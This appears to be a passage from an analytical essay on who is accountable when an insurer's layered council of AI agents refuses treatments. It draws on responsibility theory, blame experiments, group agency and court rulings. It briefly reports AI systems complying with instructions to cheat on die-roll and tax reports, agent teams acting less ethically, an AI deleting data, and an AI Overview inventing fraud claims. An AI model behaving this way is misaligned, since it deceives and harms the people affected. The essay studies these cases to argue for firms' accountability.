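The diffusion theorem also has narrower assumptions than the theorem on gaps. The agents must act one at a time, and each must know what the earlier ones did. This excludes paper ballots. Naumov and Tao mention that a majority vote by paper ballot diffuses no responsibility even though it has no dictator. The voters can't share counterfactual responsibility because none of them has any. The theorem therefore does not apply to the vote inside the insurer's council, though it can apply to the steps around it, such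 as the choice to use the council and the doctor's review.

An insurer could misuse this result by removing the doctor on the ground that she blurs responsibility. Mohsen and Naumov take a more favourable view of the overlap. They say a process has "peer *k*-oversight" if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. When *k* is two, a single faulty or rogue agent can't cause the harm unless another agent also fails to stop it. They prove that if some division of control achieves *k*-oversight, a division among only *k* agents achieves it too. Their result covers processes in which agents act in turn, so it doesn't establish how many agents should vote in a ballot. But it suggests that two reviewers who can each stop a refusal are a better safeguard than a long line of people who can't.

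Naumov is an author of both papers, and the two views are compatible. Patients benefit when several parties have the power to prevent the same harm. That overlap becomes an excuse only if each party can avoid responsibility by blaming another.

### How much does one vote matter?

Counterfactual responsibility is all or nothing, which makes it a poor measure of dilution. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* instead defines a voter's degree of responsibility for a result as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make hers pivotal. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters is pivotal, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If he wins 11–0, five others would have to switch to make any one voter pivotal, so each has a degree of 1/6. Anyone who voted for the loser has a degree of 0.

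Suppose all nine of the insurer's agents vote to refuse a treatment. In a flat council, where all the votes go into a single count, four other agents would have to switch, making the vote 5–4, before any one agent's vote could change the outcome. Each agent's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/5.

In the layered council, only three other agents would have to switch to make an agent's vote decisive. One must be in the agent's own panel, which would then refuse by two to one, and two must be in a second panel, which would approve by two to one. The agent's vote would then decide its panel's verdict, and that verdict would decide the case. Each agent's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/4, which is higher than in the flat council.

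This happens because four votes of the nine can be enough to approve a treatment in a layered council, while a flat council needs five. The difference grows with more layers, provided that every panel has three members:

| Agents | Flat council, unanimous vote | Layered council, unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1/5 | 1/4 (two layers) |
| 27 | 1/14 | 1/8 (three layers) |
| 81 | 1/41 | 1/16 (four layers) |

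Adding agents reduces each one's responsibility. But for a fixed number of agents, grouping them into panels reduces it less than counting all their votes together.

These figures assume that only votes can change, but Chockler and Halpern's definition counts changes to any variable in a causal model. If the panels' verdicts are variables too, we can change the second panel's verdict directly instead of changing two votes, so *k* falls to 2 and the degree of responsibility rises to 1/3. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may not be one right model, and sees an advantage in people having to argue about which model describes the world better. Here, 1/3 seems appropriate if somebody could have overruled a panel, and 1/4 if only the votes could change a verdict.

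The degrees of responsibility are very different in the disputed refusal, where five agents voted to approve but two panels refused by two to one. Each of the four agents that voted to refuse has a degree of 1, because changing its vote alone would have changed its panel's decision and the overall result. The manager's decision to have panels report only a yes or no also has a degree of 1 if we include it in the model, because a direct count of the same votes would have approved the treatment.

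If the insurer would otherwise have approved the treatment itself, its choice to send the file to the council has a degree of responsibility of 1 in every refusal, even a unanimous one, because no vote has to change for that choice to make a difference. Adding layers can reduce a single agent's degree of responsibility, but not the insurer's.

Chockler and Halpern point out that a low degree of responsibility is also a sign of fault tolerance. If an agent's degree is 1/5, four agents can fail together without changing the result. People build councils to get this protection, but the same redundancy dilutes each agent's responsibility, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants both reliable councils and responsible agents. This is a good reason to hold whoever runs the council responsible instead of looking for responsibility among the votes.

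Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew. In their example, only one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. More generally, someone's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should have expected before acting. Chockler and Halpern add that courts may care less about what a person knew than about what she should have known.

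Suppose the setting the manager chose for the panels changes the outcome of one request in a hundred. She has little reason to expect it to affect any particular request, so her blame for a single refusal may be small. But if the council handles 2,000 requests a day, she should expect the setting to change about twenty outcomes every day. It is therefore better to judge her for the policy than to divide her blame among individual patients.

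### Can AI agents become too autonomous for anyone to be accountable?

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to anything in particular. In the unanimous layered refusal, nine agents with 1/4 each make 2¼. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, instead treat responsibility as a fixed quantity to be shared out, and argue that for some systems there is no acceptable way to share it. Their Accountability Incompleteness Theorem rests on four axioms:

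1. *Attributability*: an agent gets a share only if it helped to cause the outcome.
2. *Foreseeability Bound*: an agent's share can't exceed the probability that it could have assigned to the outcome, given its own action and what it knew.
3. *Non-Vacuity*: at least one agent gets a share above some minimum.
4. *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns systems with a feedback cycle that includes at least one person and one AI agent, in which each member's output eventually influences its own later input. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the lowest product among the AI agents in such cycles exceeds 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of members in the smallest cycle, no allocation can satisfy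 all four axioms.

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that in a cycle of three members with an autonomy of 0.7, no member can foresee some outcomes with a probability above 0.3. The second axiom then limits each member's share of the responsibility to 0.3, or 0.9 in total, and the first axiom assigns none to anyone outside the cycle. The fourth axiom requires the shares to add up to 1, so a tenth of the responsibility is left unassigned. The third axiom plays no part in this contradiction.

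The formula held for all 3,000 randomly generated systems tested, but the paper notes that this checks only that the model is consistent. In the paper's worked examples, a hospital system has an autonomy of 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667, while a group of trading agents comes close at 0.621.

The theorem does not apply to a plain voting council. The file goes to the agents, their votes go to the panels, and the verdict goes to the worker, with no feedback at any step. Tibebu and Shemtaga state that systems without feedback between people and AI remain governable however autonomous the agents are. Adding layers only lengthens the one-way path. A debate among the agents would create a cycle, but no person would be in it. The theorem could apply if a doctor commented on a draft refusal and the agents revised it in response. If one agent and the doctor responded directly to each other,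 the cycle would have two members and the threshold would be only 0.5.

The exemption for one-way systems assumes that the contributors' chances of foreseeing an outcome add up to at least 1, but rare mistakes can violate this assumption. Suppose that twelve parties contribute to the insurer's refusals, and that each could have assigned a 5 percent probability to a certain kind of wrong refusal. The second axiom limits their combined share of responsibility to 60 percent, so the other 40 percent cannot be assigned to anyone, even though the system has no feedback.

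This suggests that the second axiom is at fault, because it equates how foreseeable an outcome is with how probable it is. A manager who knows that one refusal in twenty is wrong has foreseen wrong refusals. It would be strange if that knowledge limited her to a twentieth of the responsibility for each, and Thompson's test doesn't impose that limit.

Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, drops the second axiom. This removes the contradiction, because nothing else in the proof limits the size of a share. One party that helped to cause the harm can be held liable for all of it, which satisfies the other three axioms.

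The first axiom might still protect an insurer that stood outside the feedback cycle. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that some outcomes depend only on the cycle's members, because an outsider can't change the rules by which those members respond. But an outsider can change the cycle's inputs, as an insurer does when it picks the models and sets the thresholds. Once the formal model includes those choices as actions, the insurer is a cause of the refusal and can bear a share of the responsibility even under the second axiom.

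*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a less drastic way to deal with the leftover responsibility. Each party's share would depend on its causal contribution and on what it could reasonably foresee, and an institution would take whatever remains. In the three-member cycle above, that institution would take the missing tenth. But somebody still has to specify which institution that is, and a firm that runs a council has good reason to hope it won't be chosen.

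## Do people blame a firm less when someone or something else decides?

Under the formal test, the insurer is responsible for every refusal. But patients, regulators and jurors don't apply formal tests, so a council might still shield the insurer from their anger. It might also make the managers behave worse, if they are willing to have a council issue refusals they would be ashamed to issue themselves. Either effect could occur without the other, and most experiments measure only one.

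### Delegating to another person

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four. The first player could split 20 points fairly, with 5 each, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and a second player and 1 each for the other two. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who gained equally from the unfair split. One of the other two could then spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the other players.

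When the first player chose the unfair split himself, recipients took 4.27 points from him on average. When he delegated and the second player chose it, they took 1.31 points from the first player and 3.96 from the second. Delegating cut the first player's punishment by about 69 percent, even though he could have guaranteed a fair split.

Avoiding punishment was also a strong reason to delegate. When nobody could punish them, 17 percent of first players delegated, compared with 56 percent when recipients could. In a version with ten rounds, recipients did not start punishing delegators more as the game went on, and delegation rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

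A council has no money to lose, so another version of the game may be more relevant to the insurer. In this version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40 percent of the time. When the die chose the unfair split, recipients took 2.98 points from him, compared with 4.64 when he chose it himself. Delegating still reduced his punishment, but only by about 36 percent.

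Recipients took about five points in total from the first two players, whichever of them had chosen the unfair split, but only 3.66 when the die had determined it. So punishment shifted to the second player when he made the choice, but there was less of it overall when the die determined the split.

The insurer's front-line worker might get some of the blame even though she decides nothing. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had a spokesperson announce another player's unfair decision, and recipients punished both the spokesperson and the player who made the decision.

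Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that recipients spared the delegator because people hold a player responsible for his share of the increase in the chance of the bad result. Most people expected second players to be about as fair as first players, so delegating hardly changed that chance. This measure of responsibility predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

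It also suggests that the insurer's managers would get little protection from blame if people knew how they had chosen the models. Suppose patients expect the insurer to refuse 30 percent of requests for a treatment, and the managers pick models that refuse 90 percent. The managers' choice raises the probability of a refusal from 30 to 90 percent, and the vote raises it from 90 to 100. The managers would then bear six-sevenths of the responsibility, because their choice accounts for 60 of the 70 points.

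But people may be more lenient than the measure predicts. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which a player could take money from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share with a poorer recipient. Observers punished that player less than one who had simply kept the money, although the intermediary had no choice.

### Delegating to a machine

*Hiding Behind Machines* tested whether people avoid more blame by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person. At a German university, 149 participants solved picture puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. For some, the agent was another person; for others, it was an algorithm with the same error rate as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to €4.

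Participants were fairly generous even after failures. They gave about 44 cents more to deciders who had relied on a machine that failed than to those who had failed on their own, a statistically significant difference. When the decider had relied on a human agent instead, the difference was only about 10 cents and not significant.

The paper concludes that machines may help people evade punishment, but the evidence for this is weak. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another don't show that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the published averages and significance tests suggests that a gap this large would arise about one time in five even if the type of agent made no difference. Participants also didn't clearly exploit the machine, since 56 percent delegated to it and 46 percent to a person, a difference that could also be due to chance.

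Delegating to a person helped a lot in Zurich but little in Germany, perhaps because the second player in Zurich had chosen to be selfish and recipients could punish him for it. The human agents in Germany had only made mistakes, and nobody could punish them.

In an early experiment on AI and blame, Hohenstein and Jung's *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), people exchanged messages through an app, in some cases with replies suggested by AI. When a conversation went badly, people held their human partner less responsible if the AI had been involved. The AI was the crumple zone and drew blame away from a person, which is the reverse of Elish's cases.

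Later results are mixed. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025) found that observers held selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's, though the punishment was the same. This may be because an adviser leaves the decision to the person advised. If so, people would blame an insurer more for a council that recommends refusals than for one that issues them.

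### Where does the machine's share of the blame go?

A court can't make an AI system pay, so jurors who assign fault to one must eventually reassign that share to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as one where an AI system deleted a business's data. Each person judged two cases, dividing the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. About 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror assigned the AI 65 percent of the fault for the deleted data and declined to blame the company separately, because it wasn't directly involved. Another reasoned that the AI could delete files only because the deployer's settings allowed it.

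The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had started with the same figures in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. They reassigned the AI's share in very different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror who gave it all to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 |
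| Juror who shared it out in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Juror who shifted blame away from the deployer | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The last juror blamed the deployer *less* once the AI was out of the picture.

If the deployer should absorb all of the AI's share of the blame, then jurors misplaced some of it in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, by moving it to the victim or the user. But most of these jurors may have just scaled everyone's share up in proportion. The victim or user gained more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 judgments. Three-quarters of all the judgments in the study had put no blame on the AI, so those 26 are about 7 percent of the total. Some of these shifts may also be noise, because people who divide blame twice can change their minds for other reasons.

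This is still a problem for the insurer's patients. A juror who first blames the council might later decide that the patient should have appealed sooner, or that the front-line worker should have noticed the mistake. However, juries aren't generally lenient with companies. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but were also more suspicious of the injured people.

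### Does a system with more parts attract less blame?

The closest evidence on councils comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). British and American participants read about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts, and then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

The user's average rating was 50 when the story described a single AI system, but 28 when it described a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. The user did the same thing in both versions. If the user had ordered the hacking, splitting the system made no significant difference, and his rating was around 90 either way.

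For the insurer, this suggests that a council with many visible parts would help managers who set an innocent-sounding goal, such as "review requests efficiently", but not if people knew they had asked for more refusals. The evidence is limited because the two versions came from separate studies with different participants. The parts also worked in sequence rather than voting, and the user was a person, not a firm.

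Mentioning the developer also reduced the blame on the user. In one version, the company that made the AI had skipped safety tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants considered the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI, even though the developer was further from the harm. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. So people don't necessarily blame only the AI, and pointing to the firm that built its council could help an insurer avoid blame. People would still have a company to blame, though.

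### Do people behave worse when they share or delegate a decision?

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each if they agreed to the killing of a healthy laboratory mouse. Of those who decided alone, 46 percent took the money. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and eight mice died if even one person in the group took the money. In these groups, 59 percent took it, and every mouse died. Participants learned only afterwards that the laboratory would have killed all the mice as surplus without the study.

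The same pattern appeared when people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Forty percent of people deciding alone kept the money, compared with 58 percent of those in groups. In a second round, after group members learned that somebody had already destroyed their donation, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in groups but barely changed among people deciding alone.

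People were more selfish when they thought their own choice was unlikely to decide the outcome. Most overestimated the chance that it would, so accurate beliefs might have made them even more selfish.

The rule in this experiment was harsher than a majority vote, because one selfish person could undo everyone else's restraint. But a majority vote can also make people feel powerless. Suppose the insurer gives a doctor one vote alongside eight AI agents, and the majority decides. If each agent independently refuses 80 percent of the time, the agents split four to four, leaving the doctor to decide, in only about 5 percent of cases. In all other cases, she can tell herself that her vote made no difference.

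Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who delegate to machines. Participants privately saw ten rolls of a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways:

| How people reported the rolls | Honest participants |
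|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, found nearly the same rates among those who delegated. People cheated most when they could get the machine to lie without telling it how. Managers could do something similar by asking a supplier for a council that "controls costs", without writing a rule to refuse a particular treatment.

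In another experiment, people chose an agent after seeing how each one had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. The insurer's managers picked their models in a similar way.

The participants didn't always ask machines for more cheating than they asked of people. When they wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked a person and an AI for about the same amount on the die rolls. In a task about paying tax, they asked machines to declare 83 percent of their income on average and people to declare 85 percent.

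The agents' responses differed much more. Human agents followed only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, even though they earned more by complying. The language models followed about 95 percent of these instructions in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task. Newer models have since replaced the ones studied, so those rates may no longer hold. But a firm that replaces its human reviewers with a council loses people who might refuse to carry out a bad policy.

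A council may also behave worse than its individual members. *AI Agents Lose Moral Compass*, a newsletter article, describes an Anthropic study in which teams of AI agents met business goals better than a single agent but behaved less ethically. The article compares this to the diffusion of responsibility among people, though the comparison is speculative. The agents in the study also divided up tasks instead of voting, so the result may not apply to nine agents that each read the same file.

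It's less clear that working with a machine makes people *feel* less responsible. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes an experiment in which people with a virtual partner said they felt less in control than when they worked alone. But they also perceived a shorter delay between their action and its result, which psychologists interpret as a sign of feeling more in control.

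### How far do these results apply to firms?

The evidence that delegation changes behaviour probably carries over to firms better than the evidence about blame. The temptation to get a profitable result without ordering it is at least as strong for managers with millions at stake as for experimental subjects playing for a few cents. Lawyers and auditors may restrain managers in ways that the students never faced. But some businesses openly sell protection from blame. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a firm of interim executives that advertised its services as a way to keep a company's permanent leaders "untainted" by unpopular decisions.

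Blame is harder to extrapolate. Recipients in Zurich knew every option the first player had, while a patient may not know that a council exists. Not knowing could protect the insurer more than any experiment suggests, or it could lead patients to blame the company by default because its name is on the letter. Punishment was also easier in the laboratory, where players clicked once and gave up one point. A patient who wants to punish an insurer has to spend hours on complaints or find another insurer, which may be impossible if her employer chose the current one.

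The insurer also has less of an excuse than the delegators in these games. A first player in Zurich took a risk when he gave up the decision, because more than half of the second players chose the fair split. The insurer took much less risk, because its tests had shown roughly how often the council would refuse. The experiments show how people treat someone who gives up control, but the insurer gave up much less control than it may appear to have.

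### What would an experiment on councils look like?

None of these experiments tests a layered council, or even several AI agents that vote. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people on blame when a person and a machine each act autonomously. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) found that people who work with several AI agents misattribute errors when results arrive late.

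A direct test would show every participant the same wrongful refusal by an insurer and vary only who made the decision: a manager, a committee of nine people, a single AI agent, nine agents voting as one group, or nine agents voting in three panels of three. The votes should be unanimous, so that the flat and layered councils reach the same result. The refusal would cost participants real money, and they could pay to take money from the person playing the insurer. They would also divide the blame among the insurer, the developer, the front-line worker and the council.

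Comparing the single agent with the flat council would show whether using more agents reduces the blame on the insurer, and comparing the flat and layered councils would show whether adding layers changes that blame. Half of the participants should also learn that the insurer picked the agents because they refused most often. If this removed any reduction in blame, it would suggest that a council protects a firm only while people don't know how the firm set it up.

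If a council changed people's judgments as little as the machine appeared to in *Hiding Behind Machines*, the experiment would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Adding layers probably has an even smaller effect, so detecting it would take more people.

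## Can the council itself be the responsible party?

Some of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study put part of the fault on the AI system itself. Similar jurors would help the insurer's managers, who could claim that the council made the decision and should take the blame. A serious philosophical argument starts from a similar idea, even though the managers' claim sounds like a bad excuse. Many philosophers think a company can be responsible for harm that no employee fully answers for. If nine people can form a group that is responsible in this way, perhaps nine programs can too.

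### How a group can be responsible for what its members are not

The best-known version of this view comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List retells Pettit's example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company. But the courts looked for guilty individuals, and because the failure was the organisation's, they found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. Pettit would hold the company responsible as well as its members.

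This only makes sense if the company is an agent in its own right, and not just a name for the people in it. List and Pettit's main reason for thinking so is that a group's judgments can come apart from those of its members. Suppose an insurer's rules allow a refusal only if a treatment is experimental, a cheaper alternative exists and a delay would do no harm. Three AI agents vote on each point:

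| | Experimental? | Cheaper alternative? | Delay harmless? | Own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | no | approve |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes | approve |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | yes | approve |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | approve |

The bottom row is inconsistent, because anyone who answers yes to all three questions has to refuse. The council can avoid this by voting only on the three questions and letting the rules determine the decision, but it then refuses a treatment that all three of its agents would have approved. "The council decided" is then literally true, and nobody can trace the refusal to an agent that wanted it.

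That is a good argument against blaming the agents but a much weaker one for excusing the insurer, because someone had to choose whether to count votes on the grounds or on the verdict. List himself says that people remain responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. He claims that their shares of responsibility may add up to less than the harm seems to call for, and that the group could bear the rest. To be excused, the insurer's managers need the stronger claim that the group's share replaces theirs.

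### Does the insurer's council qualify?

List sets two conditions for an entity to be fit to bear responsibility. It must be an agent, which means it has something like beliefs about how things are, something like goals, and the capacity to act on both. It must also be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgments, have the information those judgments require, and control which option it takes.

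The council does badly on the first requirement, which is that it be an agent. By List's test, a group is really an agent if we need to ascribe beliefs and goals to it to explain what it does. We need to do this for a firm or a state, but not for the pedestrians on a street. Anyone who knows the nine votes and the counting rule can work out the verdict of the insurer's council. We may have to ask why a particular agent voted as it did, but we don't need to ascribe a further goal to the council. It carries no view from one file to the next, and the managers gave it whatever goal it has.

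Courts with several judges also decide by vote, and List counts them as group agents. But judges publish reasons, treat earlier rulings as binding and hear arguments from both sides, which gives a court a point of view that outlasts any one case. An AI council could have some of these features. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents can form group agents much as people form corporations, with beliefs and goals distinct from those of the members. The systems it describes divide up work, so that one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses trends. Nine agents that each read the same file and vote once are very different from such systems.

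Even if the council meets the first condition, its ability to make moral judgments is hard to assess. The language models inside it can discuss right and wrong at length, and philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to moral judgment. But the question here is whether the council as a whole can make such judgments. Pettit calls an entity "conversable" if others can challenge it with reasons and get a reasoned response, and a patient can't do that with a system that returns one word. If the insurer added a panel that had to read and answer the patient's objections, the council would come closer to meeting the condition, though List does not claim that any existing AI system meets it.

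The council more clearly fails the knowledge requirement. Its agents know what is in the file, but not how patients fared after earlier refusals or that the managers picked these agents because they refused so often. The council can't judge its own conduct fairly without such facts.

The strongest argument for holding the council responsible is its control over the outcome. No single agent could have guaranteed an approval, as Naumov and Tao's test showed, but all nine together could have. If we treat the nine as one agent, that agent could have prevented every refusal. The insurer could have done so too, by approving the treatment without asking the council. Counting the council as an agent therefore adds a second responsible party, but the insurer remains responsible.

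The insurer is also a much better candidate for group agency than its council. It has goals, keeps records, employs people to check whether its conduct is lawful, and can answer a complaint with reasons. It passes List's tests about as well as any organisation does, and the council looks more like one of its departments than a separate body. List and Pettit's theory therefore mostly supports blaming the insurer in this case.

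### What would anyone gain by blaming a council?

Even a council that passed every test would make a poor defendant. It owns nothing, so it can't compensate a patient, and it has no licence or career to lose. A survey of American law on Mondaq, a legal-news site, concludes that courts probably won't treat AI agents as legal persons, and notes that an agent can't pay damages or appear in court. The technology chief of Singapore's government technology agency makes the same point in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, and adds that whatever an agent does traces back to a human or a company.

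List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take full responsibility in its place, with assets or insurance to back either arrangement. The European Parliament made a similar suggestion in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to explore a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused.

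The council's fund might be too small to cover patients' losses. Suppose the insurer registers its council as a legal person and gives it $1 million, and the council then wrongly refuses treatments, costing patients $5 million. If patients can claim only against the council, they recover a fifth of their losses and the insurer keeps whatever it saved. Companies already use thinly funded subsidiaries this way. Making the council a legal person would be harmless only if the insurer remained liable for the shortfall, and in that case it's hard to see what purpose it would serve.

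A council is also hard to punish because its makeup can change overnight. If the managers swap six of the nine models and change the threshold on Monday, it is unclear whether this is still the same council that refused a treatment on Friday. Companies also replace their staff, but the law keeps track of a company by its registration, property and debts. Nothing comparable ties a new set of models to an old set's mistakes. A regulator could punish a council by ordering the insurer to shut it down, which may well be a good idea, but the insurer would bear the loss.

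*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, criticizes both halves of his proposal. It argues that requiring AI to be moral asks too much, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability to a group can fill a gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold that group responsible. I find the second objection persuasive for the insurer's council. The insurer chose the models, set the rules and kept the savings, which is reason enough to hold it responsible without treating the council itself as responsible.

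### Could we simply live with the gap?

Another response is to accept that sometimes nobody is to blame. List compares this to how we treat natural disasters, though he rejects the comparison for harms caused by an agent's decisions.

The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2022 that such gaps in responsibility can be welcome. Some choices are tragic, in that every option wrongs somebody and the person who chooses has to live with it. A hospital might have one intensive-care bed and two patients who will die without it. If a machine picks, no doctor carries the guilt. Danaher considered this relief a real benefit to weigh against the drawbacks of delegating, but he did not think it justified handing over every hard choice.

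Few of the insurer's refusals are tragic in this sense, because it could usually pay for the treatment. The argument applies better to a public health service with a fixed budget, but even there someone must decide whether the machine should favour younger or sicker patients, and that person can defend the rule in public. Delegation also relieves guilt about shabby choices as well as tragic ones. In the die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated far more when they had a machine report the rolls for them.

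Peter Königs, also writing in 2022, asked those who worry about gaps to explain more exactly when gaps occur and why one would be so bad. He was not convinced by the natural answer that firms would become careless, and for some gaps he seems right. A law can make a firm pay for harm even when nobody deserves blame, which can give the firm a reason to be careful.

But a woman whose treatment the council refused may also want to know why, and want the insurer to stop doing the same to others. A payment from an insurance fund gives her neither. Payment also does little to deter wrong refusals when patients never learn of the error. So it seems tolerable if nobody is to blame when an agent misreads one file, provided that the managers still answer for letting such misreadings become binding decisions, and that the insurer must explain the refusal, correct it and pay for the harm.

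### The airline and its chatbot

Few companies have tried to blame their software in court. The most famous attempt is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot's answer was to book at full price and apply for the reduction afterwards. Staff later said the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt claimed $880, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay a partial refund.

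The description of Air Canada's chatbot as a separate legal entity is the tribunal's summary of where the airline's argument led, though people often retell the case as if the airline had called it that. In the passage that *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) picks out as key, the tribunal records the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal then observes that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and calls this "a remarkable submission". The airline had not explained why it shouldn't be liable.

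The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and did not need a theory of AI personhood. It then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation, which the law firm Lerners sets out. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave misleading information through the chatbot, and Moffatt's reliance on that information caused a loss.

The case helps the patient mainly by showing the tribunal's attitude. A tribunal that wouldn't separate a chatbot from the website it sits on is unlikely to separate a council from the insurer that bought it. But a small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this one concerned a false statement, whereas the patient is complaining about a bad decision. She would more naturally argue that the insurer broke its contract.

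### Google's AI summaries

The Munich case comes closer to a council because it concerned an answer a machine assembled from many sources. In January 2026, someone typed the name of a German publishing business into Google, and the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a summary shown above the ordinary results, answered that yes, the business was known for dubious practices. The system had confused the publishers with other companies. None of the pages it linked to made that connection.

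On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law had long treated search engines leniently, on the view that they only help users find what others have written. The court held that the summary was Google's own statement. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) lays out the court's three main reasons in English. The summary used its own words and structure, it contained claims that appeared in no source, and the publishers might have no remedy if Google weren't responsible, since they couldn't sue the linked websites for something those websites had never published.

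That last reason matters most for councils. In the earlier example, none of the three agents would have issued the refusal on its own, so a patient who looks for its author among them finds nobody, just as the publishers found nobody among the websites. In Munich, the lack of an author among the websites counted in favour of holding the operator responsible.

Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker doesn't escape liability for a false statement just because a reader could have disproved it. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court treated the AI's statements as Google's own. But when the court weighed Google's freedom of expression, it gave the AI's opinions less weight because they came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's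 conviction.

There are good reasons not to lean too heavily on the ruling:

- The publishers won a preliminary order to stop, which doesn't require proof of fault. They didn't win compensation.
- They had already complained to Google, so the court left open whether an operator must check such statements before anyone objects.
- The court relied on the fact that only Google could influence its AI and the algorithms behind it. An insurer that rents models from several developers has less influence than that, although it does control which models vote and how the votes count.
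- Google told Reuters that it would appeal, according to Foo (2026), in *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*.

Other German courts disagree about how far this reasoning goes. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm converging on similar conclusions under different laws, with an appeal from Hamm on its way to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. But on 1 June, four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion. A perfume company had objected that searches for imitations of its fragrances produced AI summaries that named its brands. The judges called the summaries a "new search result format" and said the search engine had no decisive influence over their content (The Decoder, *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*).

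The facts partly explain the difference. The Berlin summary passed on what other sites really offered, while the Munich summary invented a link between companies. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Grünecker, also points out that the Berlin case dealt with trademarks and unfair competition, not damage to reputation. But the two courts do disagree about whether an AI's output counts as its operator's own statement. An insurer relying on the Berlin view would have to show that its council merely passes on what others have decided, which would be difficult because nobody had decided anything about the patient's request until the council voted.

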